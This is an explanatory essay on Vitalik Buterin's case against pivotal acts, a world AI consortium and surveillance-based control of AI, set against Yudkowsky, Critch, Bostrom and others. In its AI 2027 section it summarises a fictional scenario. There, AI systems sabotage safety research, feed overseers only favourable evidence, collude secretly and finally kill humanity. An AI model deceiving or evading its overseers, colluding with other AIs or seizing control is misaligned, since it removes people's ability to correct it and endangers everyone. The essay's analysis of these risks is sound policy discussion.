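# Vitalik Buterin's case against pivotal acts and single-actor control of powerful AI

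## Pivotal acts and other plans to put one actor in charge

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the world's second-most-valuable blockchain. Fortune (2023) noted that his influence extended well beyond cryptocurrency when he published "My techno-optimism", an essay on where technology should go. He thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, could end humanity. But he opposes several of the best-known plans for preventing that because they would put one laboratory, government or coalition in charge.

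Those plans respond to many safety researchers' expectation that superintelligence will be misaligned by default, meaning it will pursue goals its makers or users did not intend. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and to protect itself from people who might interfere, and nobody yet knows how to instil a concern for human beings that would hold up in unfamiliar situations. If these researchers are right, one careless developer may be enough to kill everyone even if most developers are careful, so somebody has to stop every careless one.

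### The pivotal act

The idea of doing this with a single action comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In an entry for the reference site Arbital, which the discussion forum LessWrong now hosts, Yudkowsky defined a "pivotal act" broadly as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that overturn the current situation and either secure a good outcome or drastically raise the chance of one.

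Yudkowsky keeps the term "pivotal act" narrow because almost any research can claim some indirect bearing on the fate of the world. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but would not count. One example of a pivotal act is using an AI to scan fifty human researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of work in a day and could study the alignment problem without hurrying.

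In debates about AI policy, "pivotal act" usually has a narrower sense, which comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human ability across most mental work, will kill everyone. It uses the term for a large task, carried out with an AGI, that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world".

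The case for a pivotal act assumes that even if a careful laboratory builds AGI first and manages to align it, its lead will be short, because the GPUs used to train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, with progressively weaker actors following. The laboratory could not solve this by keeping its own system too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

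Yudkowsky also does not expect persuasion to work. He argues that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them, and that in 2022 the leaders of some of the largest openly disdained talk of AGI safety. He thinks releasing a chatbot on Twitter to improve public debate would be "cool" but far too weak. He concludes that the laboratory has to use its AGI to stop everyone else while it still has few or no rivals.

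The stock example is "burn all GPUs", in which tiny machines hunt down and destroy the world's AI chips. Yudkowsky says in the same passage that he does not advocate this, because machines that had to operate throughout the open world would be needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a "mild overestimate" of how much power a pivotal act takes, and chose it partly because every pivotal act then known was something people won't discuss politely.

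Yudkowsky's position is so bleak because he also claims that no "pivotal weak acts" exist. If a harmless system could do the job, people could probably do it themselves already. He argues that an AI strong enough to stop every other AGI project is strong enough to kill everyone, and that its makers must get it right on the first serious try. He would therefore accept an AGI that performs the task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. The plan needs both a dangerous machine that obeys and people whom others can trust to command it. *AGI Ruin* is overwhelmingly about the first requirement, while Buterin's objections mostly concern the second.

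Yudkowsky's argument holds if one grants its premises, but two of them are forecasts for which he gives little evidence. "Two years" and "five actors" are round numbers with no model behind them, and the claim that rivals will not listen is a prediction about politics. Yudkowsky also says that if the powerful actors merely refrain together, they only postpone the deadline, "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts" worldwide. He mentioned such a halt only in a subordinate clause in 2022, but it has since become close to MIRI's main policy.

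### A world consortium and a world under watch

A pivotal act is something one laboratory does to the rest of the world. In the second plan Buterin considers, governments might reach a similar result by treaty. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one international institution the sole right to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium for everyone else.

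Enforcement would rely on controlling computing power, which is physical and fairly easy to detect. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. They also sketched a two-tier version, with audits and close reporting above a lower threshold and a ban above a higher one. Since chips get cheaper and more powerful, members would later have to track the chips themselves and deny them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

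The consortium's researchers would start from models at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. If they succeeded, they would expand the models slowly and share the benefits among all member states, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

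Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. Better algorithms may let people train dangerous models below the limit, so the limit would have to keep falling. Putting safety research in one place could slow it down, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Admitting every country would strengthen the moratorium but make secrets harder to keep. They do not address whether the plan is politically feasible.

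The proposal is much vaguer about who would be in charge. It covers isolated networks, biometric locks, lifestyle monitoring for scientists and prison for those who leak in some detail, but has very little on how members would direct the research or remove leaders who went wrong. In *Taking control* (2023), a second paper from the same month that proposes MAGIC, the world's only AGI project would be under "democratic oversight", but that aim still needs a mechanism. A month later, Buterin argued that such a body had a natural path to becoming a world government.

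The third plan is the most general, and it did not start as a plan for AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Neither banning the physics nor banning the materials would have worked, because students would have worked out the secret and the materials are everywhere.

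Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to prevent every serious crime, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

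Bostrom finds the milder remedies only partly effective. Deterrence does not stop people who do not mind dying. Changing minds helps little when one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers can send police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

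Bostrom does not present this as a recommendation. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system. The paper supports a conditional claim that ordinary liberal government may not survive if a black ball of the worst kind turns up. Superintelligence would be a black ball of that kind if Yudkowsky is right that ever weaker actors will be able to build it. In July 2025, Buterin objected to the common assumption that the only answer is a hegemon, a single actor too strong for all the others together to check, with the whole world under surveillance. Readers debated the passage on LessWrong under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

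### Critch's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized pivotal acts before Buterin did, in two posts from 2022. The first, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued against the view that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. Critch had heard this view from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious.

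Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he argues that this does not mean the first laboratory must stop them itself. Well before AGI, a leading company will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can then help with regulation. People who argue for a pivotal act overlook this possibility because they assume that technologists have to do everything themselves.

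The other half of the objection is that intending a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous even if nobody ever carries it out. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors has to recruit people who are comfortable with that, and such people find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or, as the team grows, to trust one another. When staff leave and talk, competitors learn that the laboratory is prepared to break into their property. They then fear for their safety and race harder to build AGI first. Critch does want humanity to have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build it.

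The second post, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), keeps the goal of moving humanity onto a safer path but no longer relies on a single agent to do it. Critch's example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a distributed network of pulse emitters, which would shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it under their own authority. Critch concedes that the coordination would be very hard and does not predict that it would succeed, but argues that this route is safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone.

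Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the "world global dictatorship" that operates the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refuse. Yudkowsky wrote that the point of saying "burn all GPUs" was to be frank that such things are scary. A plan can sound gentler simply because its author has left it vague, and nobody can tell whether Critch's plan is less frightening until Critch makes it more specific.

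This criticism of the example is hard to answer. Other commenters soon asked what the emitters would do about a false alarm in China or Russia, and whether a clever AI could hack the system meant to detect it. Spreading a task over many institutions does not by itself remove the coercion from it. But Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would work, and the reply does not address the argument about intentions. A laboratory that announces a plan to disable its rivals still frightens them, even if the alternative is vague.

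The underlying disagreement between the two is about how much warning there will be. If alarming but survivable capabilities arrive years before AGI, outsiders have time to see them and act, and the pivotal act looks reckless. If the dangerous system arrives suddenly, a laboratory that refrains may be blameless, but everyone may die anyway. Another participant in the debate distinguished two senses of "safer", which can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. Critch's argument is strong that refraining is safer in the first sense, but it depends on an assumption about timing to show the second.

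### What MIRI asks for now

By 2025 MIRI was campaigning for governments to halt the development of superintelligence internationally. It no longer looked to a careful laboratory to build it first and then end the race.

People dispute what MIRI intended earlier, and much of the evidence is recollection. On LessWrong, one commenter remembers conversations at MIRI about melting all GPUs. The commenter had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told that it would have to be much bigger than that. Others trace the idea back to MIRI's early ambition to build a friendly AI and let it "optimize" the world. A defender replies that advising whoever builds AGI to use it well is very different from planning to seize the world oneself, and that nobody should present the latter as MIRI's known plan. The published texts do not settle the dispute. *AGI Ruin* says that someone must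 perform a pivotal act but does not name MIRI. Yudkowsky's Arbital writings admit that an AI that carries out its operators' tasks would remain a temptation to them for as long as they used it.

Whether a halt to AI development counts as a pivotal act depends on the definition. The defender on LessWrong says that it does and that MIRI is still working on a pivotal act in this form, though this is a commenter's description, not an official one. A halt fits the Arbital definition, since a ban that held would drastically improve the odds. It does not fit the sense in *AGI Ruin*, where the actor uses an AGI to stop the others. A ban needs no AGI or victorious laboratory, but it does need states willing to police one another's computers.

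## The 2023 essay: why Buterin rejects both a world AI authority and a free-for-all

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune reported that he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted more enthusiasm about technology and saw markets as the way to build it. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade does great harm, and points out that gains in life expectancy over the last century far exceed the losses from both world wars. But he makes an exception for AI, because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 8% or 9%, down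 from about 10% the year before.

The essay won praise from people who otherwise disagreed about AI. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of AI catastrophe, had ever shared approvingly. Oliver Habryka (2023), who runs LessWrong, posted *My techno-optimism* there a day later. He agreed with a lot of it but had conflicting feelings about trying to create such movements and ideologies. Buterin attributed the warm reception to his taking seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will create a totalitarian world government.

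### How a government could become permanent

The second fear starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". A despot with a large empire could not watch everyone and had to rely on local agents, who diluted his orders. Some places therefore always kept some freedom in practice, and opponents could regroup there. Local strongmen sometimes used that freedom to rob people, but it also limited the harm a bad government could do.

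Modern transport made distance less of a limit on rulers' power, and Buterin thinks this partly led to the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI may now remove the limit set by human attention, because software can interpret what cameras and phones collect. A government can let a protest go ahead, identify the people who came, and go after them quietly later. In the interview Buterin said Russia already does this. Automation also reduces the number of people a ruler needs. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

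Rulers have also needed people willing to fight for them. Soldiers can refuse orders, and Buterin credits humans in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. A robot army would remove this check. A drunk dictator angered by insults on Twitter could send an invasion force across the border within hours. If all these limits disappear, Buterin thinks a regime might achieve lock-in, meaning a political order that can no longer be removed or corrected.

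None of this requires superintelligence, which makes the argument harder to dismiss. But the argument is more about what rulers could do than what they will do. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft are not much worse than they are, given that they know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans. A regime that controls only one country also may not last, because it can lose a war to rivals abroad. It is safe only if it rules the whole world, which is why a world authority over AI worries Buterin so much. He told Wiblin that putting all the power into one organisation would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape".

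Buterin uses OpenAI as his example of a safety plan that depended on a few people. Its non-profit board was supposed to hold back the company's profit motive if it risked blowing up the world. He calls the outcome an abject failure. The board, by his count five people, acted on secret information and would not explain itself until employees threatened to quit en masse, and the employees sided with the billionaire chief executive. The episode also shows one of the old limits still working, because the board had to back down when it could not run OpenAI without the staff. The board could have ignored the staff if AI had been doing their work.

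### Whom would people trust with it?

Buterin writes that the default path of many people who worry about AI leads to a minimal AI world government. His near-term example is the MAGIC consortium, and his longer-term example is the pivotal act, which he describes as a single action by an AI that leaves humans in charge of a world where defence is easier. This description is gentler than Yudkowsky's because it omits the need to stop rivals. Buterin included that need in 2024, when he told Wiblin that the AI might develop all the defensive technologies he favours and "burn every chip farm", then disappear. He also acknowledged that central control has advantages, since fewer developers would be racing one another and somebody could press a kill switch.

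In the essay, Buterin thanks Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for feedback and review. This shows that Soares commented on a draft, but it doesn't imply that he endorsed it.

Buterin's "main practical issue" with both plans is that people do not trust any specific governance mechanism with the power to carry them out. This is a serious problem for MAGIC, because a treaty body needs governments to join and citizens to tolerate it. Without trust, it will probably never exist. The objection is weaker against a pivotal act, because a laboratory that burned the world's GPUs would do so without asking permission.

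In either case, distrust does not refute the claim that the plan is necessary. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger from ever weaker actors, somebody has to stop them, whether or not anyone can be trusted to do it. If nobody can, the situation is worse than people thought, but that does not give them an alternative.

The lock-in argument better supports Buterin's position here. He writes that even if top-down regulation reduces the risk of extinction, it may increase the risk of permanent totalitarianism. This is an objection to the plan itself, and its strength depends on how much the authority would change each risk. If a world authority would cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points, someone who thinks permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction should oppose it only if it adds more than five points to the chance of tyranny. Buterin gives a number for extinction but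 none for lock-in, with or without an authority. Wiblin worries about both risks, but was more sympathetic to the view that centralisation may be acceptable as the lesser of two evils.

*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a LessWrong post about the interview, accepts much of Buterin's fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author used to assume that humans would not control a superintelligence and that centralised power was fairly safe, and now doubts both. The author thinks governments will probably take over AGI projects before anyone reaches superintelligence, and that the people in charge will want an AI that follows their instructions rather than one that serves everybody's values. Even a technically successful project could therefore keep a dictator in power forever.

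The author still thinks the "least doomed" option is to give an obedient AGI to a trustworthy enough government or consortium. If a democracy held that AI, a single failure would be enough for someone to become emperor, but the democracy would only have to last until it had used the AI to work out how to build one that serves humanity as a whole. The author thinks the chance of finding trustworthy hands is decent, though lower than it seemed before the interview. The post offers little support for this estimate beyond the West's good record with centralised power over the last couple of centuries, and Buterin argues that AI removes the limits that were in place during that period.

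How much people trust authority also depends on where they grew up. Wiblin attributed his own trust to a childhood in Australia, and Buterin replied that he is from "Mother Russia". But Buterin thinks distrust of authority isn't limited to libertarians. Many people might accept their own government as a world dictator, though far fewer would accept one picked at random from the major governments, such as the American, Russian or Chinese one. An international consortium also has to overcome this distrust of other countries' governments.

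### The polls

Buterin supports his claim about trust with polls he ran himself. He asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran the poll on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body), which gave nine results. A majority preferred the delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. Buterin concedes that each poll was small, but argues that the uniformity of the results makes up for it.

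Agreement across the nine polls can make up for small samples, but not for biased ones. As Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers tend to be people who want decentralised alternatives to state-run money, so it is unsurprising that they dislike a monopoly. If the same sort of person answered on every platform, nine matching results are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. The respondents' willingness to wait ten years is a little more informative, because people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency presumably like new technology, and Buterin himself was surprised by how heavily they voted for delay.

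Respondents also could not vote to let everyone build advanced AI immediately, and they did not have to say what they would want if a delay were impossible. They could choose the delay without considering who would enforce it, which is the problem a pivotal act is meant to solve. So the polls show that none of three possible monopolists was popular with one technically minded audience, even when the alternative was a decade without the technology. They do not show what the wider public thinks, or whether either option could work.

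Given the results, Buterin asks whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for biomedical uses, might be more popular than licensing if governments also required the remaining models to be open source. He thinks licensing schemes have met popular resistance because they restrict AI development to fewer people. A ban might be more popular, but it would also need an enforcer. Buterin acknowledged this by 2024, when he told Wiblin that a real pause would probably require a great deal of what people would call global government. Once those powers existed, he expected others to fight for control of them and turn them against technologies he supports, such as genetic engineering to raise human intelligence.

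### Why many AIs may not stay balanced

Opponents of a single authority mostly prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the others. Buterin sees the appeal, and told Wiblin that this is better than building one central god and hoping it goes well, according to any political theory based on human experience so far. But he doubts it would last, because an AI that can improve itself may very quickly get far ahead of the rest, and once AIs are more powerful than people, nobody can restore the balance.

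Buterin uses Ethereum to show how much work it takes to maintain a balance of power even when no superintelligence is involved. The computers that maintain the network can run any of several competing programs, called clients, and the Ethereum community has tried to prevent any one client from controlling more than half of the network. The share of one client, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin stresses that people deliberately coordinated to bring this about and that the market did not produce it automatically. The result still looks like a success for the old libertarian hope that social pressure can do the job of an antitrust regulator.

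If anything, the comparison makes polytheistic AI look easier to sustain than it would be. An operator who gave up Prysm could install another client that did the same job, and Prysm was not trying to take over the network. An AI company with a lead has strong commercial reasons to keep it, and a misaligned superintelligence might use force to keep its own. The Prysm figures also don't show how quickly one AI could pull ahead, which the argument from self-improvement depends on. Buterin notes that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. Nielsen agrees and is very sceptical that several powers could stay level, because information economies so often have one winner.

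Even if the balance were stable, Buterin worries that humans might end up as pets. When he asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably while AIs called Minds make the important decisions. A future in which humans stay in command, as in *Star Trek*, seems unstable to him. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. Given enough time to talk, they could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

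Nielsen thinks this leaves out some caveats, since chess computers are vastly better than people yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. His example is a fair warning against assuming the better player always ends up in charge, but the championship admits only humans, and business and war have no such rule. Wiblin questioned whether being looked after would be so terrible, since he had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what his parents were doing. Buterin accepted that people differ, but pointed to those who make over ten million dollars and keep working. He thinks the wish to do bigger things is a fundamental part of being human.

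### Defensive technology

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and comes from e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological progress in general. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially without relying on a large central authority, and to discourage those that make attacking easier. He credits effective altruists, who had already proposed this under the name "differential technology development", but he puts more weight on liberal and democratic values.

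Buterin's political argument is that people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. Switzerland leaves a lot of power to its cantons, and he thinks it could survive this way partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The open Eurasian steppe made such decentralization harder to sustain. He wants technology to provide the kind of protection that mountains gave Switzerland. If vaccines arrive faster, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread disease. If the internet is more secure, they have less reason to violate everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

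Buterin divides these technologies into four groups:

- **Large-scale physical defence** is mostly infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as satellite internet. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation.
- **Biological defence** includes better air filtering, faster vaccines and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens.
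- **Cyber defence** deals with attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is. One tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove, for example, that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
- **Information defence** deals with more disputed threats such as scams and misinformation. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes on Twitter, which displays the corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of, so no central authority has to decide what is true.

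Buterin bases much of his confidence on smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, all problems that one generation of technology caused and deliberate effort later reduced. A commenter on LessWrong objected that people had years to react in all these cases, while with superintelligence they might have only one try. Buterin had already put AI in a different class from ordinary inventions and never claimed that its problems would fix themselves, but none of his examples involves a first failure that kills everyone.

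Another commenter suggested that if additional computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, people who control most of the computers and weapons could use weaker but reliable AIs to defeat a stronger one that escapes. A third worried that AI may favour attackers, because manipulating a person is straightforward to optimise for, and teaching an AI to protect that person is much harder.

Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if the world is fundamentally friendly. But like Bostrom in his vulnerable world argument, he worries about undiscovered "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to destroy civilisation. He suspects that the only sensible policy towards such recipes is not to learn them. A year later, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) added that some recipes may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever other technology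 people have. He finds a recipe for making black holes implausible but takes self-replicating nanomachines seriously.

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen also asks who will pay for defence. Safety is a public good, so companies tend to supply too little of it, and the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin told Wiblin that he had often heard this criticism, and also the complaint that his programme suits people who expect superintelligence in fifty years but not those who expect it in five. He replied that his own expectations cover that whole range, and that even a short delay is more useful if people know what they want to do with the time.

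### Merging with the machines

Buterin acknowledges that defensive technology does not settle what to do about superintelligence. He writes that someone will eventually build one unless a world government can find and stop every small group with a few GPUs, and that people with ordinary tools could not hold their own against it. Yudkowsky reasons similarly but concludes that somebody has to stop all the others, whereas Buterin concludes that humans have to become superintelligent too.

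The path starts with ordinary software. An artist would correct a picture as the AI makes it, instead of accepting whatever comes back from one prompt. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological changes to the brain might follow, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. Buterin argues that with human feedback at every step, people would have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and the AI would be less likely to act against human values. He also thinks this message would appeal to developers, whom the safety movement mostly tells to stop. Because the interfaces could read and alter people's thoughts, he wants a security-minded open-source movement to take a leading role.

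Nielsen is more pessimistic about open source because only a tiny fraction of people can modify the code they depend on, and the toolmakers keep control of everyone else. In his 2024 essay, he warns that brain-computer interfaces might create new risks of misuse even if they help against a rogue superintelligence.

Wiblin called merging humans with AI a "false hope". He thought dangerous AGI might arrive within five or ten years, before the interfaces were ready. He also doubted that the human half would contribute anything, and compared merging to building an aeroplane around a bird to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. Buterin answered that intelligence, unlike flight, is hard to specify. He argued that success in the world depends heavily on politics and deception, for which evolution has prepared humans well, and that engineers already build AI around humans in a sense,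 because they train it on text and video that humans made.

This is a reasonable answer for the near term, but AI's need for what humans have already produced doesn't show that it will keep needing humans. Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually favour minds that are less and less human, and that they might even lose consciousness. Wiblin concluded that everything depends on whether the world can ban AI that has no human part, which he thought would be very difficult. If he is right, someone would still have to stop developers who prefer to build such AI, even if humans can merge with machines.

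## The AI 2027 dispute: can others defend themselves against the leading AI?

In 2023 Buterin argued against a single controller mostly by asking whom people would trust with AI and how rulers might use it. In July 2025 he added an argument about the AI itself. He was responding to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project had published in April as their best guess at the next five years. The scenario has two endings, which diverge in late 2027. In one, an American company slows down to build an AI whose reasoning people can read, and humans remain in control. In the "race" ending, the company doesn't slow down and everyone dies.

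### The race ending

The fictional company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and quietly sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

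Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than any human could, and it ensures that the committee sees only evidence that it is safe. By mid-2028 it controls OpenBrain's computers almost completely. America and China both fill special economic zones with robot factories and arm against each other on their AIs' advice. In 2029 they agree to replace the two AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which they expect to serve both nations. But the AIs have made their own bargain, and Consensus-1 inherits the misaligned goals of both. In mid-2030 it finds humans too much of an impediment. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

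AI 2027 places the killing long after humans have lost control. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping it.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin published *My response to AI 2027* on 10 July 2025. He left aside how soon superintelligence will come and whether it is dangerous by default, though he said he expected it later than 2027. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario's own infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

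Buterin concedes that such defences have three preconditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that are not all controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments choose local and open-source technology or all rely on one supplier. He writes more about hacking and persuasion, where pessimists tend to consider defence hopeless.

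In the race ending, all three preconditions have failed by 2030, because Consensus-1 has no rival and has captured both government and media. Defences such as better air filters would not save anyone by then. Buterin's argument therefore depends on events diverging from the scenario years earlier, while someone independent can still build the defences.

### The disease arithmetic

Buterin proposes defending against biological weapons by cleaning indoor air with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light. He also wants devices that alert people to an infection within hours, sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He doubts that a biological weapon could reach most of the world unnoticed if there were enough sensors.

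Buterin estimates how much a combination of defenses would lower a disease's basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the number stays below 1. He suggests that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by 3 and a modest immune boost by 1.5, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. He gives a range of 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

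Measles is usually estimated to have a basic reproduction number of 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, so the claim only just holds. A tenfold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works as well on the infections that get past the others. Cleaner air alone would leave a quarter of infections, and quarantine alone would leave a third. But people close together may infect each other despite the filters, and before any device warns them. If every infection that got past the filters also came before a warning, quarantine would add nothing. The total reduction would then be sixfold, and measles would still have a reproduction number of 2 to 3. That is the worst case, but Buterin gives no source for the individual factors, which are illustrations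 and assume that nearly everyone has the equipment.

An attacker could also infect many people directly. At a reproduction number of 0.67, each of them would lead to about three cases in total, counting the first. Buterin says that an AI war fought with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous, and that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules). He is aiming for deterrence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not attack if the attack could easily go wrong. In the scenario, though, Consensus-1 is already very cautious and waits until it is sure of winning. Better defences might only make it wait longer, which helps if people use the time to find out that it is misaligned.

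### Hacking

Buterin expects defence to win in the end, whereas many security professionals think defenders can do little more than patch bugs quickly and stockpile other bugs to deter attackers. He argues that an attacker will find many bugs while only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, but that once such tools are openly available, developers can run them on their code and fix the bugs before release. Some bugs will survive because human intentions are complicated or because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant software, but he does not think this applies to the systems that keep people alive.

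Buterin's evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. That is weak support for such a large claim. His better argument starts from the scenario's own assumptions. If a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot write code without these flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

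Recent tests show how strong AI attackers already are. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

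This is bad news for organisations that rely on today's best practices, but it is weaker evidence against Buterin. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The test also measured only attack, whereas Buterin's forecast is about software that its developers have already searched for vulnerabilities with equally capable AI.

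Defenders can use the same skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. A developer with that model could find some flaws before an attacker did, but would still have to write a fix and get everyone to install it. There is less evidence that AI is speeding up those steps. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a British programme to explore how government can use frontier models safely in cyber defence, which is still far from the routine use that Buterin's forecast requires. So far, attacks have become cheap before software has been hardened. Buterin expected this gap in the short term, and his case depends on how long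 it lasts.

### Persuasion

Buterin wants people to be able to resist a superhumanly persuasive AI through a less centralised information ecosystem and a personal AI for everyone that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. An early example of such an AI is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for scams and rumours on the user's phone. A personal AI could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the persuasive one. Getting one to everyone would take too long on the scenario's timeline, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

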